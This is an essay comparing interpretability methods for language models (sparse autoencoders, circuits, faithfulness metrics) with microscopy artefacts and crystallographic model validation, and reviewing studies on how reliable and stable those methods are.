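In 1898 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi stained nerve cells with silver and saw a dark network inside them. Biologists argued for half a century about whether the network had been there before he added the silver. The stain worked on some cells and failed on others, different recipes gave different shapes, and the structure was hard to see in living cells. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued that it was an artefact, because fatty material in cells can form very similar shapes during preparation.

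Electron microscopy changed biologists' minds about the Golgi apparatus. In the mid-1950s Albert Dalton and Marie Felix saw, without using silver, stacks of flattened membranes in the part of the cell that Golgi's stain darkens. In the 1960s Palade's own laboratory used radioactive labels to trace newly made proteins through the apparatus on their way out of the cell. The evidence for the structure no longer depended on the suspect stain, and researchers could also measure something it did by other means.

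The mesosome had the opposite fate. From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw pockets of folded membrane inside many bacteria. They proposed that these mesosomes helped separate copies of the DNA, build the wall between dividing cells or produce energy. They usually prepared the bacteria with chemical fixatives, which preserve a cell's structure. In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers learned to freeze bacteria so fast that they needed no fixative, and mesosomes were small, rare or absent in the frozen cells. When researchers added a fixative before freezing, mesosomes appeared again.

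Historians and philosophers disagree about why biologists gave up the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that no general rule about evidence had decided the matter. Several techniques had once shown mesosomes, so a rule of trusting agreement between techniques would have supported them. Sylvia Culp replied that agreement did decide it, because the results that depended on the fewest doubtful assumptions were mostly against mesosomes. Robert Hudson thought that agreement mattered less than either of them supposed, and that microscopists rejected mesosomes because they had learned that the usual preparation was unreliable and could produce them.

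Hudson's account fits the freezing experiments best. It also explains why the earlier agreement was such weak evidence, since many of the techniques that agreed shared a step, the chemical treatment of the bacteria.

### Two instruments that fail in different ways

In "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981), the philosopher Ian Hacking explained why we should believe in structures too small to see with the naked eye. Bas van Fraassen had denied that people observe things through microscopes at all. One of Hacking's examples was a set of small dots that electron microscopes show in blood platelets. When researchers treat the platelets with a fluorescent dye and use a light microscope instead, the dots appear in the same places. The two methods rely on different physical principles, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

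Suppose each instrument has a 5% chance of showing a false dot in a particular place. If their errors are independent, the chance that both show it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If all the false dots come from a chemical that the researcher used to prepare the specimen for both instruments, the chance is still 5%, and the second instrument adds no evidence that the dot is real. The mesosome could pass a test of agreement between instruments in this way.

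Hacking also argued that people learn to see through a microscope by doing as well as by looking. A biologist pushes a fine needle into a cell, injects a fluid and watches what happens. Manufacturers draw a labelled grid, shrink it photographically and make a tiny metal copy. Anyone who looks at the copy through a microscope sees the same labelled grid, and knows that the image is right because the manufacturer made the copy with that pattern.

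In *Experience Generalized* (2025), the philosopher John Norton objects that Hacking chose the wrong standard by asking how well a microscope's images compare with ordinary sight. Sight is unreliable, since it can make a still pattern seem to roll like waves, and it is also unnecessary. In ptychography, a microscope takes many slightly displaced images, each too blurry to help on its own, and a computer works out a sharp picture from them. Some early radar screens showed an object's distance as the height of a blip and looked nothing like a view of the surroundings. Norton thinks all that matters is whether a physical process connects the instrument with the object in a way that lets people infer the object's properties.

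Norton is right about sight, but his criticism does not affect Hacking's argument from coincidence, which works equally well for two instruments that produce columns of numbers. Norton himself requires people to be able to tell an object's real properties from artefacts, and comparing independent instruments is one of the main ways to do this.

A sparse autoencoder is more like ptychography than a magnifying glass, because an algorithm has to compute a feature before anyone can see it. This is not an objection by Norton's standard, and the process is certainly connected to the network, because its inputs are the network's activations. But his argument also implies that the fact that a feature looks meaningful to a person is poor evidence that the instrument works.

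### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers had learned this from saliency maps, the heatmaps that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains what a network has learned should change completely when the network's weights become random. Some popular methods produced maps that hardly changed. These maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture and has no access to the network. People had found the maps convincing because the outlines fell on the right objects.

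Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the original network and on three versions with random weights. The first version was the network before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, throughout the model in one version and everywhere except the steps that turn tokens into numbers and back in the other.

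They then took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a large language model describe each feature from the text that activated it. Given only the description, the language model had to judge which passages had the right tokens highlighted. The researchers scored these judgements by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks did worse in the smallest. An earlier study of a one-layer model by Bricken and colleagues had also found that the scores separated trained from random networks.

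A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its features had accurate descriptions. One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Any one passage contains only a few of the many words in the language, and a random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers. Suppose that z is a list saying which words are present, with mostly zeros, and that the columns of D are the words' directions. The activations are then x = Dz. A layer of random weights, W, turns them into

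Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same, so a second network trained to find a short list can still find it. Real layers also apply a fixed function to the result. In small experiments on random networks with such a function, Heap and colleagues found signs that it may make the activations look sparser.

They supported this explanation with a control in which they fed the trained model fresh random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent pattern. The scores fell almost to chance. The describing model had therefore described real regularities in the activations of the random networks, rather than inventing patterns in noise, but training had not produced those regularities.

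The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude only that good average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite work on chess-playing models in which trained networks gave much better features.

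The result is therefore less damaging to autoencoders than the 2018 result was to some saliency maps. It shows that a high score for a researcher's descriptions of features isn't evidence that the model has learned those features. A random network could also produce a feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous", but it is much less likely to produce one that responds to the same idea in several languages.

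### The same data with a different start

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the autoencoder finds features that are really in the model, changing the seed should make little difference to which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order but different seeds.

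Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair the features one to one so that the features in each pair were as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. An autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both sets, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

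These are far more matches than chance would produce. The layer's activations in Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, and in a space of that size the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others has a cosine of only about 0.15. The autoencoders' features therefore reflect something in the activations, but fewer than half of them matched.

When nine autoencoders were trained from different random seeds, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would appear in none of them. So some features must be much more likely to recur than others. Many of the features found in only one autoencoder still had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart, with a similarity of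 0.10, responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose found that longer lists of features overlap less between runs. This counts against the simplest defence of the features, which is that they are all real and each autoencoder has room for only a random selection. If a network had 100,000 equally noticeable features and each run listed 30,000 at random, two runs would share about 30% of their lists. If each listed 60,000, they would share about 60%. The features could still all be real if the extra ones in longer lists are rarer and harder to learn.

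Other studies have found much more agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a tiny autoencoder with five seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of the same size on GPT-2 Small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights on one layer of GPT-2.

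| Study | Model | Features per autoencoder | Share that recurs in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | several sizes | 94% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |

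The studies in the table differ in model, layer and matching rule as well as size. They also differ in the type of autoencoder, which affects stability. The older kind, which penalises large total activation, gives more stable features than the TopK kind, which keeps only a fixed number of features for each input. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two at a similar sparsity, 81% of features in the older kind recurred in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% in the TopK kind. But the older kind reproduced only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Stability is therefore not a simple measure of whether features are real, since a researcher can increase it by accepting a worse reconstruction.

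More training did not solve the problem either. In the TopK autoencoders, the share of features that almost never recurred fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Stable subspaces

In the best reply to these findings, Gerasimov and colleagues argue that when a feature fails to recur, the new autoencoder may have described the same region of the activations using different directions.

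An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest cosine between any direction in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67. The two runs therefore share no features by the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space.

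The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which they placed in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders roughly recovered the plane itself. In GPT-2, too, the main directions that summarised one run's unstable features also summarised the unstable features of other runs well.

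Some concepts may have no single correct direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, but an autoencoder has to represent it with separate directions. Two runs could choose different directions without either being wrong, and the real part of the network would be the plane. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an autoencoder that learns only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

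This reply is weaker than it seems. In GPT-2, the unstable features together occupy the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Any two 470-dimensional subspaces of that layer must share at least 172 dimensions (470 + 470 − 768). The agreement between runs seems to go well beyond that minimum, but the claim that both runs use this large region is much weaker than the claim that a particular feature detects court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

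Their evidence about which features matter is more reassuring. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things, such as punctuation or fragments of words. This is good news for a broad description of GPT-2, but a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one connected with deception, has more reason to worry, because rare features are the most likely to depend on the seed.

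Gerasimov and colleagues also ran Heap and colleagues' check by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features' descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining with new seeds can therefore expose a problem that description scores miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

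### Longer and shorter lists

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, so a complete list of a network's features should stop changing once the autoencoder is large enough. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the smaller autoencoder already had the information and now includes it twice.

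Lin and Liu report that about a third of a larger autoencoder's features are missing from a smaller one, though the exact share depends on the sizes. In the pair for which Leask and colleagues give a count, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features, or 43%, had no close match among the smaller one's 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Most of these features reduced the error when added to the smaller autoencoder, and together they reduced it by almost 10%.

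This shows that a short list of features is incomplete, so a researcher who finds no feature for lying in an autoencoder can't infer that the model doesn't represent lying. It doesn't suggest that the features are artefacts, just as leaving streets off a map of a country doesn't suggest that the streets on a city map are imaginary.

Another of their findings is harder to dismiss. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two to describe a blue square. A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and would need only the "blue square" feature. Because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, it favours the nine combined features even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

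To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 feature directions learned by the first from 2,304 simpler features, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the simpler features picked the right original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler features also resembled those that small autoencoders learn directly from the network.

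The breakdown captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the larger features were not just sums of the smaller ones. Even so, this is the finding most like the discovery about mesosomes, because researchers changed a setting of the instrument and some of the structures changed in a way that the instrument's workings explain. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a size to suit the task, and are uncertain whether networks have a single correct set of units.

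### Where the analogy fails

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over microscopists because they can read a network's activations without changing the network, whereas a biologist who fixes and stains a cell alters it before looking at it. Reading the activations therefore can't produce an artefact like the mesosome, but analysing them can, and so can an intervention that pushes the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

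Microscopists had the advantage of understanding lenses from work unrelated to cells, and they could test a microscope on objects they already knew. An interpretability researcher can read every weight in an autoencoder, but she can't tell from them whether its built-in assumptions about features are true of the network, which is part of what she hoped to discover.

The closest thing to Hacking's metal grid is artificial data with features that the researcher chose herself. On such data, Heap and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly when it had the right penalty for using too many, and Gerasimov and colleagues recovered 80 of their 100 features almost perfectly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, however, most types of autoencoder recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. Autoencoders therefore work on some artificial data but not all,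 and nobody knows which kind a language model resembles.

The analogy also assumes that a network has natural parts. Cells have membranes, and a Golgi apparatus processes proteins whether or not anyone has stained it. Training adjusts a network's weights only to improve its output. Many researchers expect training to produce separate parts because they are efficient, but nothing requires it to. If it doesn't, several lists of features could describe the network equally well, and there would be no fact about which one is real.

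### A second instrument for networks

Training a second autoencoder with a new seed is like using a second microscope of the same make. It can expose accidents of training, but both autoencoders will share any error that comes from the method itself. A different type of autoencoder is only slightly more independent, because it is still trained to rebuild the activations from a short list of directions. Agreement between the two types resembles the early agreement about mesosomes.

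A probe is more independent because it learns from labels that people supply and doesn't have to reconstruct the activations from a short list of features. Its reliance on labels is also a weakness, because the researcher has to think of the property beforehand.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens may be the best candidate so far for an independent check on an autoencoder's features. It derives its direction for "spider" from the effect on the model's later words, and it needs neither labels nor a trained list of features. An autoencoder finds its directions only from patterns in the activations. If its feature for spiders pointed the same way as the lens's direction, the match would be comparable to finding the same dots in a platelet with an electron beam and a fluorescent dye. This would work only for features that correspond to single words. For other features, researchers could use the neurons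 themselves, which exist independently of any autoencoder, if the October 2026 claims about how readable neurons are prove correct.

Interventions can help too, as they did for Hacking's microscopists. If a researcher strengthens the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude and the model starts writing about the bridge, she can see the effect in the model's text, which the autoencoder did not produce. This is good evidence that the direction can affect what the model writes about. It doesn't show that the feature is a single unit, because adding a mixture of "bridge", "San Francisco" and "famous landmark" might have the same result. She could test whether it is a single unit by adding each component separately, then checking whether the full feature has any effect that the components don't have when added together in the same proportions.

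All these instruments are built on the assumption that a feature is a direction. An autoencoder, a probe and the lens could all give the same direction for "Tuesday", and a researcher who relied on that result could still miss that the model represents the days of the week in a circle.

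## The comparison with crystallography: a model can fit the data and be wrong

A researcher can find real parts of a network and still put them together wrongly, in a circuit that matches her measurements well. Protein crystallographers, who work out the positions of thousands of atoms from indirect evidence, have also published some structures that fitted the evidence but were badly wrong. These mistakes changed how they measure fit and what else they expect of a model.

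### From spots to atoms

A protein crystal contains a huge number of copies of one molecule in a regular array. The crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of separate beams, called reflections, which each make a spot on a detector. Each reflection is a wave with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). With both values for every reflection, crystallographers could add up the corresponding waves to map the crystal's electrons, which would show where the atoms are. But the detector records only intensities, which give the amplitudes and not the phases.

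For example, suppose a one-dimensional crystal produces two waves of equal amplitude, one with a single peak per repeat of the pattern and the other with two. If the waves peak at the same point, they add up to one tall peak there. If the second wave shifts by half its wavelength, they add up to two lower peaks, each about a fifth of a repeat from that point. The intensities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether each repeat contains one atom or two.

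Crystallographers estimate the missing phases in other ways, such as adding heavy atoms to the crystal or starting from the known structure of a similar protein. They draw a first map, build a model of the atoms into it and calculate the reflections it would produce. A program then refines the model by moving its atoms to bring the calculated amplitudes closer to the observed ones. The refined model supplies new phases for a better map, and the cycle starts again. But errors in the model cause errors in its phases, so the next map tends to show the same mistakes.

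The usual measure of fit is R, where Fo is an observed amplitude and Fc is the calculated one:

R = sum of | |Fo| − |Fc| | / sum of |Fo|

If the observed amplitudes are 100, 50 and 50 and the model gives 90, 60 and 50, then

R = (10 + 10 + 0) / (100 + 50 + 50) = 0.10

A low R is weak evidence that a model is right, even though a perfect model would have an R of 0 if the measurements had no errors. *To B or not to B*, a paper on how to describe the movement of atoms in such models, explains that R normally falls during refinement because refinement minimises a closely related quantity. A typical model has four adjustable numbers for each atom, three for its position and one for how blurred that position is, so a model of a protein with 1,000 atoms has 4,000. A poor crystal may give fewer reflections than that. With this much freedom, a program can make a wrong model fit the data.

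### Holding data back

In 1992 Axel Brünger proposed that crystallographers leave some reflections out of refinement and calculate a separate R on them, which he called the free R. A correct model should predict these reflections too. Crystallographers usually set aside a random 5–10% of reflections, according to *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions*. Suppose two held-out reflections in the example have observed amplitudes of 80 and 40, and the model gives 50 and 60. The free R is then (30 + 20) / 120, or about 0.42, which makes the R of 0.10 much less impressive.

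Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones showed in 1995 how far apart R and free R can be. They took data from a protein whose structure they knew and deliberately traced its chain backwards, so that the model was wrong almost everywhere. After refinement, the model had an R of about 0.21, which would have looked respectable in a publication. Its free R was about 0.62, no better than the roughly 0.59 expected from randomly placed atoms. For comparison, *Deformable complex network for refining low-resolution X-ray structures* reports an average gap between free R and R of 0.058 for 16 structures refined by its method.

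The free R also helps crystallographers decide how complicated a model should be. *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies* (Krause, Niepötter and colleagues, 2017) uses held-out data to distinguish extra parameters that improve a model from those that only overfit. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* advises users of the Phenix software that a model may have the wrong parameters if R falls while the free R rises.

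A free R helps only if people act on it. Between 2001 and 2005 Geoffrey Chang's group in California published structures of proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. The structures had high free R values, but crystallographers tolerate high values when the data are low-resolution. In 2006 another group published a very different structure for a related protein. Chang then found that a program his group had got from another laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map. His group retracted five papers, beginning with three in *Science* in December 2006.

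Crystallographers now work under stricter rules. Since 2008 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, has required them to deposit the measured reflections along with the model, so anyone can repeat the refinement. The archive also produces a validation report for each structure, and many journals ask to see it. The report gives the free R and lists unlikely features, such as atoms that are too close together.

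These features are unlikely because chemists have measured the bonds in many thousands of small molecules and know their expected lengths and angles. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that overfitting that severely distorts a molecule is no longer really possible now that refinement programs routinely use these values. On this view, known chemistry now largely guards against the overfitting that Brünger wanted the free R to detect. *Structural biology data archiving* says that the most important checks on a model use independent evidence, including prior knowledge that played no part in building it. For example, the behaviour of mutant proteins can count for or against a structure even though it has nothing to do with X-rays.

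### A circuit can overfit too

A circuit is also a model that somebody adjusts until it fits. The circuit for sentences with two names contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. A program that searches this many possibilities for high faithfulness on 100 sentences may well find a circuit that fits those sentences better than others. If the researcher then reports faithfulness on the same sentences, her score corresponds to R. To get something like a free R, she has to measure faithfulness on sentences the search didn't use.

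New sentences are easy to make, but they may not be independent enough. Wang and colleagues generated all of theirs from 15 templates, so a sentence with new names still has the wording of an old one. Microscopists who image molecules with electrons instead of X-rays have a similar problem. *Tools for macromolecular model building* explains that their data points can be strongly correlated, so a random selection of them isn't independent of the rest. A stricter test of a circuit would leave out whole templates. A researcher could find the circuit with ten of them and add a head only if it improves faithfulness on the other five. She would need more templates for the final test.

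### One circuit, many scores

Even if researchers held out sentences, they would still have to decide what to measure on them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier works on circuits and found that no two used quite the same ablation method. They then scored the two-name circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had obtained the circuit's published score of 87% by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages.

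Wang and colleagues specified the connections between the circuit's heads as well as the heads themselves. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This result is awkward because ablating connections is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. The score fell when heads' activations were replaced with those from another sentence instead of averages, and when ablation covered every position in the sentence instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out.

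The circuit's score even depends on whether a researcher averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit substantially higher scores.

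Averages also hide large differences between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the percentage is then calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples. A correct account of the mechanism should match the model on more of those examples.

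Some of this variation arises because researchers ask different questions, not because the measurement is unreliable. Replacing a head's output with an average keeps the information that a name belongs at this point in the sentence, while replacing it with zero removes that information. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for explaining why the model produces a name at all, and averages for explaining how it chooses between two names. Either choice is reasonable, but a score of 87% means little to a reader who doesn't know which replacement the researcher used. Crystallographers also use several variants of R, but they agree closely enough on conventions to compare structures from different laboratories.

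### Tests that a circuit can fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced a single score with tests that a circuit passes or fails. The strictest three are:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win on 40% to 60% of examples.
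- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to networks that researchers built to carry out a known program. The others include the induction circuit, which continues "the cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

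| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two-name and greater-than circuits, both at the bottom, come from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller networks. Removing about 20% of the connections in the two-name circuit, or 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, would cause little loss of faithfulness.

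The equivalence test is an odd standard because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every example fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half the examples and 3 too low on the others passes, although it is a far worse copy. Failing this test is therefore not very informative. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes unless the data show that it falls short, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit.

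The two circuits from GPT-2 Small did better on the more lenient tests. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if researchers had only found patterns in noise. The circuits seem to include many important connections and some unimportant ones, and to leave out something important.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

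A crystallographer who collects new data from the same kind of crystal expects to get nearly the same structure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how far this is true of circuits. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights on the two-name task, the greater-than task and a task that involves matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. They found the circuits with fast automatic methods that estimate how much each connection matters and keep the important ones.

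To imitate the effect of having different data, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. From a set of, say, 100 examples, it draws 100 at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear twice and others not at all. They did this 100 times, found a circuit each time and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

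Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The average across models and tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. That overlap is far from random, but it would be alarming in a protein structure.

Part of the instability comes from the bootstrap itself, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. When the researchers generated new examples instead, the average index was 0.790. It was 0.799 when they reworded the prompts, but that figure leaves out the verb task, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

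Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to single connections. When they measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With the fast approximation, it was often larger than the average. But averages over many inputs vary less than single measurements. If an effect averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 0.05. Strong connections should therefore stay in the circuit when the data change, while those near the cut-off for inclusion enter or leave it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that borderline connections may explain some of their results and that a circuit could have a stable core even if those connections change. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

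Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10. They shared only three connections. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their error rates are no reason to prefer either. This is the closest parallel to a protein traced backwards, because two circuits that can't both be complete fit the full model's behavior about equally well.

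The results for the two-name task in the same model are less worrying than they appear. Some settings produced circuits with almost nothing in common, but all the circuits had 12 connections or fewer and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Nobody should have accepted any of them, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

### Error bars and scrambled networks

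*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same group, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some activation patterns correlate with whether a film review is positive.

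Correcting for multiple tests removes that mistake. A harder case is a result that is well above chance but no better than the same method gets from a scrambled network. Suppose a probe is right 75% of the time when guessing would give 50%. If it is also right 74% of the time on scrambled networks, the network's training has contributed almost nothing to the probe's success. The paper recommends turning this comparison into a formal test. If a researcher scrambles the network 20 times and the probe does better on the real network than on any scrambled one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

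It also proposes a general way to score explanations. An explanation should answer questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero, and its error is the average gap between its answers and the network's:

error = average over questions of the gap between the network's answer and the explanation's

R has nearly the same form, with reflections as the questions. This suggests improving the free R for circuits by holding back kinds of intervention as well as sentences. A researcher who found the circuit by ablating one head at a time could test it by ablating several at once. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they searched for groups of heads on which their circuit and the full model disagreed, and found large gaps.

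*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses another source of false confidence. Researchers often watch a score during an experiment and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. Asiaee uses margins that remain valid however often someone checks the score. With 2,000 tests, a simple 95% margin for a score between 0 and 1 is about ±0.030 if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. The simplest margin that allows repeated checking is about ±0.070. A more efficient version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, reduced this to about ±0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 Small.

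Asiaee tested five circuits for the two-name task, with between 3 and 13 heads. Restoring each circuit's activations in a corrupted run recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the model's normal preference. With the efficient method, he could certify after about 100 to 120 tests that each circuit recovers at least 0.90 on average. But a circuit of 3 heads and one of 13 can't both be the whole mechanism, and their scores are nearly the same. The scoring also counts any recovery above 1 as exactly 1, which hides the overshooting that worried Miller and colleagues.

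His other experiment shows how much a certificate depends on the choice of test. He simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping only some of the 512 neurons in one layer. In both the original and the simplified network, he then copied activations from one image into the run on another, and counted how often the two networks gave the same answer. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version, which kept 256 neurons, agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, it agreed only 69% of the time, and he couldn't certify any version at 90%. Asiaee says that his method certifies an estimate and can't show that an explanation captures the real causal structure.

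### Networks with a known answer

Kleywegt and Jones could tell that their backwards model was wrong because they already knew the protein's structure. Interpretability researchers can also know the right answer in advance if they build a network to carry out an algorithm they chose. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this by translating a short program into the weights of a small network, without any training.

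Even then, the correct circuit can depend on the kind of intervention. One Tracr network computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. If a researcher replaces the connection's activation with its value on another input, nothing changes, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit. If she replaces it with zero, the network loses track of position, so the connection seems essential. Earlier researchers judged three automatic methods against a circuit that included the connection, although the methods were looking for the circuit without it, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the circuit without the connection, and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

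Success on Tracr networks may not carry over to language models. A compiled network does one job and doesn't need to represent many features with few neurons or include backup heads. When Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of circuit, the built-in circuits passed every strict test and the circuits from GPT-2 Small passed none. The circuits from GPT-2 Small may be incomplete, or trained networks may not divide into clean circuits at all.

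InterpBench, a collection of test networks published in 2024, reduces the difference. The networks were trained to follow known algorithms internally, so their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. But people still wrote the algorithms, and a network trained without that constraint may find a solution that no programmer would think of. A method that fails on these test networks clearly needs work, but success shows only that it can find the kind of mechanism people design.

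The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a network represents a particular quantity. In the second part, methods that learn directions from labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. The benchmark lets researchers compare methods on equal terms, which had been difficult because there were so many faithfulness scores. But since nobody knows the true mechanism in most of these models, it has to score circuits by their effects on behaviour, and two different circuits can get the same score.

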